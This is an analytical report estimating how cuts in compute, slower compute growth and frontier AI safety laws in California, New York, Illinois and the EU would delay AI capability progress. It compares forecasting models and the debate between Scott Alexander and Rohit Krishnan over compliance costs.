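| Cut in research compute | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.06 months | under 2 days |
| 10% | 18.6 months | about 18 days |
| 50% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 90% | 33.1 months | 15 months |

The delay is this short in large part because compute keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that halving research compute would cause a delay of 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't grow at all. He also shows that taking the compute from customers instead of research wouldn't delay any capability.

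Gan assumed these inputs rather than estimating them. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chose the elasticity and the growth of compute himself. Changing the elasticity has only a modest effect on the delay. He tries values from 0.3 to 1 in the second paper, and by the arrival formula, halving research compute would delay arrival by 2.9 to 5.4 months.

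Even an elasticity of 1 doesn't produce a long delay, because compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that has lost half its research compute always has what it would otherwise have had six months earlier, so it is never more than six months behind. Losing nine-tenths is equivalent to losing 3.3 doublings, so the delay is at most about 20 months.

A temporary loss causes even less delay. If the developer in Gan's example halved its research for the first six months and then returned to full speed, it would finish about three weeks late. Halving research from month 12 to month 18 would delay it by about six weeks, because by then each month contributes more of the total. If it stopped capability research completely for the first six months, it would finish only 2.4 months late, as long as it kept adding chips during the halt and could use them all afterwards.

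### Slower growth is worse than a one-time loss

A policy that slows the growth of compute behaves differently, since the gap it opens keeps widening. Suppose a developer loses no compute, but its compute now doubles every 12 months instead of every six. Gan's equation allows a direct comparison with a one-time loss, both for his 18-month period and for a hypothetical capability that is five years away at full speed:

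| What happens to research compute | Delay if 18 months away | Delay if five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half is lost, growth continues | 4.1 months | 5.8 months |
| Nine-tenths is lost, growth continues | 15 months | 20 months |
| Nothing is lost, growth rate halves | 4.5 months | 37 months |

Only the 4.1-month figure is Gan's own result. Over 18 months, losing half its compute delays a developer about as much as losing half its compute growth. Over five years, slower growth causes a delay of more than three years, nearly twice the delay from a one-time loss of nine-tenths of the developer's compute.

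Compute growth may slow without any government action. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argued in 2025 that investors would want to see returns before paying for the next expansion, and that each expansion takes longer to build than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to around 2035.

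This slowdown may not have started yet. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, though he calls this a fast case. If growth does fall to 2.2-fold a year, compute will take 10.5 months to double, so losing half of it would cause a delay of at most 10.5 months. The same confiscation or tax would therefore cause a longer delay when the industry is growing more slowly.

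### Seven years from a slowdown after 2028

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that slower growth of compute could delay some capabilities by seven years. They forecast AI's "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

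Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the compute used to train the model and A is how much better algorithms have made each unit of that compute. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to be steady, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so algorithms must improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

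growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that s is constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether s is constant. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. A constant s fitted well across about four orders of magnitude, although performance levelled off somewhat at the top.

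For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute grows roughly as before until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

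Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows. If AI improves faster before 2028 than the 2019–2025 trend, more milestones will arrive before the slowdown, and the delays will be shorter. They will be longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay to week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

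The seven-year figure depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. The steady growth of both compute and the time horizon doesn't prove this, because other inputs, such as OpenAI's staff, also grew exponentially. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the result little.

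Automating AI research could make a much bigger difference. The model excludes what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast holds only until such a process begins. If it began before 2028, a slowdown in compute growth after 2028 would cause much less delay.

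### What if compute stopped growing in 2027?

The AI Futures Project's model does account for AI speeding up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the current version, which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) and when it will become superintelligent, or much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

One of the model's developers used it to see what would happen if training and experimental compute stopped growing at the start of 2027. With the default settings he used, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030, and superintelligence follows 16 months later. With compute frozen, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and superintelligence follows well over five years later.

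The interval from the start of 2027 to the Automated Coder becomes roughly four times as long. This is because the freeze affects progress in two ways:

1. Developers can no longer train on more and more compute. About half of progress comes from this growth in training compute, and that half stops.
2. Algorithms also improve more slowly, because developers can't run more and more experiments. The developer estimated that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experimental compute, and the rest from people. Without it, algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half over the first 12 years.

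Half of the remaining half is a quarter. This rough calculation leaves out automation, but the full model includes it and gives nearly the same answer. As AI takes over more coding, the extra labour helps but runs short of compute for experiments. In the model, extra coding labour alone cannot raise research effort more than 15-fold.

The delay depends heavily on when the freeze begins. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because developers have two more years' worth of chips and much less progress left to make. Getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence still takes four years instead of 16 months, so even a late freeze substantially slows the period that most worries many supporters of a slowdown.

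### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

In 2026, forecasters using the same model estimated that takeoff would be about six times slower for a company that suddenly had only a tenth of its research compute. This was their median estimate, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. They assumed that compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs would all fall by the same proportion.

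The AI Futures comparison looks inconsistent with Gan's formula, in which losing nine-tenths of research compute stretches 18 months to only 33, or 1.8 times as long. Part of the difference is that Gan's developer keeps adding compute, while AI Futures compares a company whose compute is frozen at its current level with one frozen at a tenth of that level. If compute is frozen in both cases in Gan's model, the ratio rises to √10, or about 3.2.

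The rest comes from how the two models treat training. In Gan's model, the developer needs compute only for research. In the AI Futures analysis, a company also needs compute to turn a better algorithm into a better AI model. With a tenth of the compute for training, it needs more efficient software to reach the same capability, and each further gain in efficiency is harder to find.

Suppose the cut reduces research effort by a factor r, and ideas become harder to find at the rate β, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. The slowdown N, once progress has settled into its new rhythm, is approximately

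N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The AI Futures Project estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times the experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, so r is about 2.5. If β is 1, N is √25, or 5. The company does research 2.5 times more slowly, and it needs software twice as efficient to reach any given capability, which makes further improvements twice as hard. If ideas barely got harder to find, N would be close to 2.5, and if they got harder to find extremely quickly, it would be close to 10.

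A real cut in compute might cause a longer delay than the analysis estimates, because the analysis treats training as one continuous run in which the company keeps benefiting from all the compute it has already used. If a new design required the company to train a model from scratch, it would have to do so with a tenth of the chips.

On the other hand, a company can partly replace compute with better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures an algorithm's value by how much compute it saves, so a 2x improvement gives the same result with half the compute. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. One 2x improvement could therefore offset the loss of half a developer's training compute. But the loss still causes a delay if the developer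 would have made the same discovery without it. A company short of compute is also less likely to make discoveries that require large experiments.

### Why the estimates range from days to years

Much of the disagreement between these estimates disappears once one looks at what each calculation does to compute:

| Calculation | Change to compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Research share halved, growth continues | 4.1 months later |
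| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth slows from about 2028 | Up to 7 years later for month-long tasks |
| AI Futures Model, frozen in 2027 | Growth stops, nothing lost | Automated Coder about 9 years later |
| AI Futures Model, frozen in 2029 | Growth stops, nothing lost | Automated Coder about 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model, a tenth of compute | Nine-tenths lost, then frozen | Takeoff about 6 times slower |

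The remaining dispute is over how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues model it as depending entirely on compute, so progress would eventually stall if compute stopped growing for good. In the AI Futures Model, progress would continue at about a quarter of its former speed.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also gives compute most of the weight (65 to 88%) and labour the rest. But its author, Thomas Kwa, also assumes that AI takes over more and more research tasks, leaving people to concentrate on the others. In his model's median case, AI automates 99% of AI research by late 2032, even though compute grows more slowly from 2030. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This makes it less likely that a gradual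 slowdown in compute growth after 2030 would cause a delay as long as Whitfill and colleagues' seven years.

Kwa calls his parameters educated guesses, and the AI Futures Project asked AI researchers for their opinions. None of these weights comes from observing a frontier developer that lost compute. The difference in delay between a one-time loss of compute and slower compute growth is more reliable than any particular date, because it follows from how fast compute has been growing.

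### Which interventions could cause a long delay?

Most taxes, fines and compliance costs lower the level of compute without lowering its growth rate. If a tax made compute 10% more expensive, a developer with the same research budget would have about 9% less research compute every year. In Gan's example, this would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 16 days. The tax could delay it by years only if it discouraged investors from paying for future expansions.

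A moratorium on new data centres would cause a longer delay. If compute stayed flat for the first 12 months of Gan's period and then grew as before, the period would end about seven months late. The delay would be shorter if developers stockpiled chips during the moratorium and installed them all when it ended. A moratorium that lasted many years would begin to resemble the 2027 freeze.

Fixed limits are the most likely to cause long delays, because they become stricter as technology advances. If a developer's total compute would otherwise double every six months, a government cap at the current level would leave it with 1/64 of the compute it would have had after three years. A permanent ban on selling a country the most advanced chips has a similar effect if the country can't make comparable chips itself. A rule that always let the country buy last year's chips would leave it about a year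 behind. A cap on the size of individual training runs is weaker than a cap on total compute, because developers could use their remaining chips for experiments.

Governments could also slow the growth of compute by making power plants, data centres and chip factories take longer to build. American environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expected them to be less of an obstacle for AI. But these restrictions take effect slowly. Blocking a new chip factory at the end of 2026 would hardly affect the supply of chips before 2030 or 2031, too late to delay the Automated Coder if it arrives on the AI Futures Model's default date.

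All these figures are for the developers whose compute the government restricts. A freeze in one country would delay the frontier by much less if rivals elsewhere were close behind and kept adding chips.

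## Are safety rules for frontier developers costly enough to slow them?

The safety rules that now apply to the largest AI developers require them to write documents, test models and report accidents. This work takes money and staff time, but the rules don't take away any compute. The direct cost is almost certainly too small to slow frontier research noticeably. People disagree about the indirect effects, such as slower decisions, and nobody seems to have measured them.

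### What current rules require

Three American states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

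The three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and they place most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
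- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the model's release;
- send the state a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

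New York and Illinois impose nearly the same duties but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. They also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid either its share of the costs or a fee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this rule from January 1, 2027, and requires the safety framework and the yearly audit from January 1, 2028.

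In the European Union, similar duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content for every general-purpose model. Developers of the most advanced models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

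### Which duties can hold up a model?

A rule can be expensive without delaying anything, or cheap and still make a developer wait. The duties differ a lot in this respect:

| Type | Duty | Where | Could it delay training? | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety framework | Three states | Only if the framework calls for a halt | Only if the framework calls for a halt |
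| Disclosure | Report on each new model | Three states | No | Yes, until the report is ready |
| Disclosure | Statement of ownership and contacts | New York, Illinois | Yes, until the developer files it | Yes, until the developer files it |
| Testing | Model evaluations | EU | Rarely | Yes, if testing finishes last |
| Audit | Yearly outside check | Illinois | No | No |
| Limit on development | Decision on whether a model's risk is acceptable | EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer decides against going ahead | Yes, if the developer decides against going ahead |

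New York and Illinois require a filing that resembles a licence in that a developer can't legally proceed without it. The statement is unrelated to model safety and mainly covers who owns the company, where its offices are and whom the state should contact. A developer renews it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if something important changes. The agencies may ask for more information, so the requirement could become more burdensome later.

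The safety framework has more potential to stop a training run. A developer that promises not to train a more dangerous model until certain safeguards are in place breaks the law if it trains one without them. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer pays up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

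State laws also require developers' frameworks to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. The critic of Matthew Barnett's forecast doubted that governments would restrict this kind of use. These laws make developers explain how they decide, but leave the decision to them.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act doesn't cover models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Once a developer sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, its duties cover risks from the model's development, under Article 55 as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

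The closest thing to a limit on development is in the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to comply with the AI Act. According to the commitments on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. A signatory that took this seriously might stop a training run, but it sets the criteria and makes the decision itself.

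Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but developers won't need the auditors' approval for their models. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet. If there aren't enough qualified auditors by 2028, some developers may miss the deadline and break the law, but they won't have to stop training while they look for one. By contrast, the shortage of staff at the US drug regulator caused delays because companies needed its approval before they could sell a drug.

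### How much of this is new work?

A rule adds costs only when it makes a company do something it wouldn't have done anyway. Legislators in California and New York wrote into their laws that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also include the required report in the model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which suggests they didn't expect it to hurt them much. It seems unlikely that they supported it to put competitors at a disadvantage, because the laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the work.

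Levi and colleagues point to an emerging patchwork of state laws, which might multiply the cost of compliance with each new state. It probably hasn't so far, because the laws' definitions and duties are nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Some rules still differ, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents and Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries, but a company can meet most of them by following the strictest version everywhere.

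### Alexander's estimate

In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the cost, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, and reasoned roughly like this:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities. He estimated their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumed that an AI company would need $25 million to do the same work.
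2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.
4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1%.
5. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If training becomes 2% more expensive, America's best model can be 10/1.02, or about 9.8, times bigger than China's.

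Alexander considers a tenfold lead in compute equivalent to one or two years. On that scale, a drop in the lead from 10 times to 9.8 times sets America back three to six days. Gan's formula gives a similar figure, less than two days, for a 1% loss of research compute.

The biggest uncertainty is the price of a training run. Alexander was guessing what an unreleased model would cost, and other people have used far lower figures. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) cites a forecast that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027. At that price, $25 million of testing adds 2.5%, not 0.1%. Multiplying by ten for friction would give 25%, though the multiplier probably wouldn't still apply, since the people Alexander asked were thinking of much larger runs. On the other hand, Alexander compares a full year of testing with a single run, and a developer that trains several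 models a year can spread the cost across them.

Wilson's own estimate for a high-quality set of tests before release was about $235,000. She compared this with the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, of which it is 0.12%. Alexander's percentage is almost the same, though his figures for testing and training are both over 100 times larger. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both calculations are rough. Wilson also left out delay, which is among the things that Alexander's contacts say make up most of the cost.

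Alexander's other inputs have held up reasonably well. By May 2026 none of the American chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped, so legal sales hadn't reduced the compute lead. The size of the lead barely affects his result, since a 2% increase in cost shrinks any lead by about 2%. He correctly predicted that outside audits would come next, and Illinois adopted them within a year. Nobody knows what they will cost, so his extra 1% is still a guess. He also left out the EU's rules, which American developers must follow to sell in Europe.

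Alexander did consider that his estimate might be ten times too low, so that a rule would add 10% to the cost of training, and that there might be ten such rules. He replied that restrictions on chip exports would still matter more. That may be a good answer about the race with China, but it doesn't show that the rules wouldn't slow AI. Together, the ten rules would double the cost of training and cut America's lead from tenfold to fivefold, which on his scale is a loss of about four to seven months.

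### Krishnan's reply

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the writer Rohit Krishnan accepted most of Alexander's premises but rejected his conclusion. He argued that the 1–2% figure holds only if a company can keep safety compliance strictly separate from its other work, which he thinks no organisation can do. People have to coordinate with evaluators and wait for decisions, so the whole company tries fewer ideas in a given time.

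Krishnan gave the example of Facebook's legal department, which he put at around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He thinks the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5%, though he acknowledged that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

The comparison has three weaknesses. When a commenter questioned the figure of 2,000, Krishnan explained that he had worked it out from about 500 lawyers in 2018 and a later doubling, and that it probably included people who weren't lawyers. He also had no measurement of how much the department slows Facebook down, which is the question in dispute. Finally, a legal department handles all of a company's legal problems, whereas Alexander was estimating the cost of a few safety rules.

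Krishnan thought compliance work might put off the brilliant young researchers AI companies want to hire. Commenters disagreed, and one who knew many researchers said nearly all of them wanted to build AGI with some care and many had ended up at Anthropic. Complying with EU rules is also largely applied research on testing models, which people are generally happy to do. Krishnan still expected most researchers to dislike doing a lot of this work, though both sides had only anecdotes.

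He also worried about vague rules whose benefits nobody can measure, and about rules that accumulate. He argued that financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after September 11 and drug regulation all began with sensible precautions and then expanded.

The record for frontier AI is mixed so far. California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers with lower revenue file a simpler report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that New York dropped third-party audits from its final law. But Illinois later adopted audits, so the largest developers face more duties than they did a year earlier.

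Alexander thinks a small rule today might prevent a heavier one later. If a minor AI disaster caused a panic, governments might treat AI as they treated aviation after September 11. A cheap rule that halves the chance of a disaster could therefore leave the industry freer in the long run. This is plausible, but it depends on the rules preventing disasters, and Krishnan doubts that current proposals do much for safety.

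### A tax or a speed limit?

Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that Krishnan was counting friction twice. Alexander had put the testing itself at only 0.1%, then multiplied by ten to cover complexity, personnel and delay. Krishnan said he was happy to accept 1–2% as an insider's view of the extra cost. But he saw friction as a structural limit on how fast a company can move, and thought Alexander was treating it as a tax.

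A safety rule can slow a developer even if it costs almost no money. Suppose a developer needs 26 weeks to build each model and uses each one to help build the next. A rule that adds a week of waiting to every cycle raises the time per model to 27 weeks, which cuts the developer's pace by 3.7%. After three models, the developer is three weeks behind, a much longer delay than a 1% loss of research compute would cause. Spending more money can't make up for the lost weeks if the developer has to wait no matter how many chips it owns.

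Alexander's 1% figure might include a delay of this kind, since the people he asked mentioned delay. But they gave their answer as a share of training costs, and we don't know how they converted weeks into dollars.

Krishnan is right about the current rules only if they delay researchers as well as customers. Most of the duties in the table can't delay researchers. The state laws let a developer publish its report on the day of release, and they set no minimum testing period. If the rules do slow research, the cause is probably internal review, such as a legal team insisting on signing off before researchers can use a new model in their own work.

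Krishnan's argument works better as a warning about future rules. He wrote that most of the regulations under discussion didn't yet seem to have the effect he feared. Some of his examples, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, mainly burden organisations that use AI rather than frontier developers.

### What would settle the disagreement?

We would need to know how long developers wait, not just what they spend. The most useful record would show when each model finished training, when the company's researchers began using it, and when the company released it. If the wait before internal use grew after January 2026, and companies blamed reviews that SB 53 required, Krishnan would have a strong case. If only the wait before public release grew, research might not have slowed.

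Comparing companies would help separate the effect of the rules from other reasons developers might be getting more cautious. One commenter on Krishnan's essay noted that the leading developers, with the possible exception of xAI, already did nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If legal duties slow research, a company that used to do little testing should slow down more than one that used to do a lot. Researchers could also compare companies on either side of the $500 million revenue threshold, much as economists studied French firms with 49 employees, but very few companies train models large enough to count.

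The estimates by Wilson and Alexander don't provide this evidence, and no developer seems to have published what it spent complying with SB 53 or the EU's rules in 2025 or 2026. Some figures should appear soon, because New York will charge large developers for administering its law and Illinois's audits will have a price from 2028. But these figures will mostly cover direct costs, which both sides already agree are small. A developer's staff surveys or records of how researchers spend their time would be better evidence of friction.

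### Rules meant to slow development

Some people want rules that would slow AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed ways to pace development, including what Gan calls a safety-case regime. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would cap that risk. A company over the limit couldn't just publish its results and carry on, as it can under the state laws.

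In the project's worked example, three leading companies go through the takeoff period at full speed, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The safety-case regime lowers the probability to about 40%. These probabilities are the project's judgements, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. In his own model, he represents the regime as a 12-month pause in capability research, during which safety research continues. That pause is roughly 200 times as long as the delay that a 1% loss of research compute would cause.

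Gan also calculates what would happen if all three companies had to devote the same share of their compute to capability research, set at the level best for them jointly. They would then take 69 months instead of 18, which by his arrival formula means cutting the research share from 50% of compute to about 0.06%. Such an extreme cut makes sense only because he assumes that catastrophe is very likely at full speed. Still, it shows that a rule would have to go far beyond a 1% cost to delay AI by years.

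Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, committing themselves to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company can still choose how much compute to put into research and gains as much as before from getting ahead.

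That conclusion follows from how he built the model, which leaves out the kind of friction that worries Krishnan. If the accord's audits take up a lot of senior researchers' time, they could slow development a little. But the accord gives auditors no power to make a company stop, even if they find serious problems.

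## Can AI companies lose customers without slowing research?

An AI company can lose customers without slowing its research, at least for a year or two, because its researchers can use the chips that served those customers. Critics of the harm argument therefore expect many AI rules to hurt the industry while the frontier advances as fast as before, or faster. Defenders of the argument reply that sales, and investors who expect future sales, pay for the next chips, so losing customers eventually reduces research. Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026, can be used to roughly estimate both effects.

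### Rules on use

Many AI rules govern the use of AI in hiring, medicine, schools or transport but don't limit how developers train models. One critic, who would welcome a moratorium on frontier training, predicts that a patchwork of such rules will shift chips and skilled people from products to research. He would give up self-driving cars to hold off a dangerous superintelligence, but he thinks rules on use will mostly hold back products like these and speed up the research that could lead to one.

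Colorado's AI Act is a good example, although it never took effect. The state passed it in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it with a narrower law on May 14, 2026. The new law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services. From January 1, 2027, anyone using such software must tell people about it, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider. Developers must document the software's intended uses, limitations and types of training data. Legislators dropped the 2024 act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making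 for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

None of these duties makes a developer train less or wait before training. The law also doesn't cover a general-purpose language model if its developer doesn't configure or market it for these decisions and forbids customers from using it for them. A frontier developer can therefore avoid the law by giving up some sales, which would harm the industry without directly affecting research.

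Nobody knows how large those lost sales would be. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The loss is probably small for a company like Anthropic. Much of its growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026), and Colorado's law affects little of that work.

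### What happens to the chips?

In his paper on safety research, Gan adds two more shares to the research share x: s for safety research and i for customers. Together they make up all of a developer's compute:

x + s + i = 1

In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends only on the share of compute used for capability research. If a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, that share stays the same and every capability arrives on its original date. Gan starts with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. When he raises safety to 14.8% and cuts customers to 35.2%, takeoff still takes 18 months.

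Gan's regulator caps capability research at 50%, whereas a law like Colorado's leaves that choice to the developer. If the developer gave the same 9.8 points to capability research instead, Gan's arrival formula implies that the period would end about a month early. If the developer lost all its customers and gave their 45% to capability research, the period would end about 3.4 months early. But this assumes that total compute would keep growing at the same rate with no customers to pay for it.

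The chips themselves seem fairly easy to switch from serving customers to research. In its Form S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it shares out between serving customers, its own staff's everyday use, and researching and building new models (quoted in Gan). Research also increasingly resembles serving customers, because both involve running finished models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, relies heavily on synthetic data, which a model has to generate.

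However, a company that loses customers can't shift all of its resources to research. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may be stuck with unsuitable leased or dedicated infrastructure. Staff are harder to reassign than chips, because a salesperson, or an engineer who connects Claude to hospital records, usually can't take over frontier research. The company could spend their salaries on researchers instead, but few people can do that work.

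### How much compute could move?

Gan calculates from the filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Not all of this was capability research, since it includes safety work, free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the breakdown:

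| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Spending |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free users | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

Research already uses a large share of compute, which limits how much it could gain from lost customers. If every paying customer left and researchers took over all their compute, research would have at most 40% more compute. With Gan's elasticity of 1/2, research would then go about 18% faster. If a rule removed a tenth of paying customers' use, research would have about 4% more compute and go 2% faster. A developer that spends a smaller share on research could gain more. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development.

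Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it can supply. Suppose employers in Colorado stop using Claude to screen job applicants. A software company that wanted more capacity can take their place, so Anthropic's sales hardly fall and it has no extra chips for research. A rule on AI use frees compute only if it removes more demand than waiting customers can replace, or if the remaining customers pay so much less that research becomes a better use of the chips.

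Gan suspects that Anthropic already turns away paying customers to keep compute for research. If so, Anthropic values the last chip it uses for research at more than customers would pay for it. A narrow rule on use would then do the company little harm, despite what opponents of regulation fear, and would not speed up its research, though the critics predict it would.

### Customers pay for the next chips

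Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on using AI also affect its developers, because the rules raise users' costs, fewer people adopt AI, and developers earn less. They say such rules can be as onerous as rules on the models themselves, and often much more so. They would rather regulate the few large companies developing frontier AI.

This argument is much stronger for Anthropic now than it was in early 2025. In the first half of 2025, its compute cost twice its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so investors had to pay for much of the compute. A year later, compute cost only 55% of revenue, so sales could cover all of it.

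Each customer also brings in far more money for the compute it uses than it used to. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid, so losing a customer freed compute worth almost as much as the lost sales. By the first half of 2026, it spent only 15 cents. Losing a dollar of sales now frees 15 cents' worth of compute for research, but Anthropic also loses most of the other 85 cents, which could have bought more compute later. Some of the 85 cents would have gone to marketing and to partners that resell Claude.

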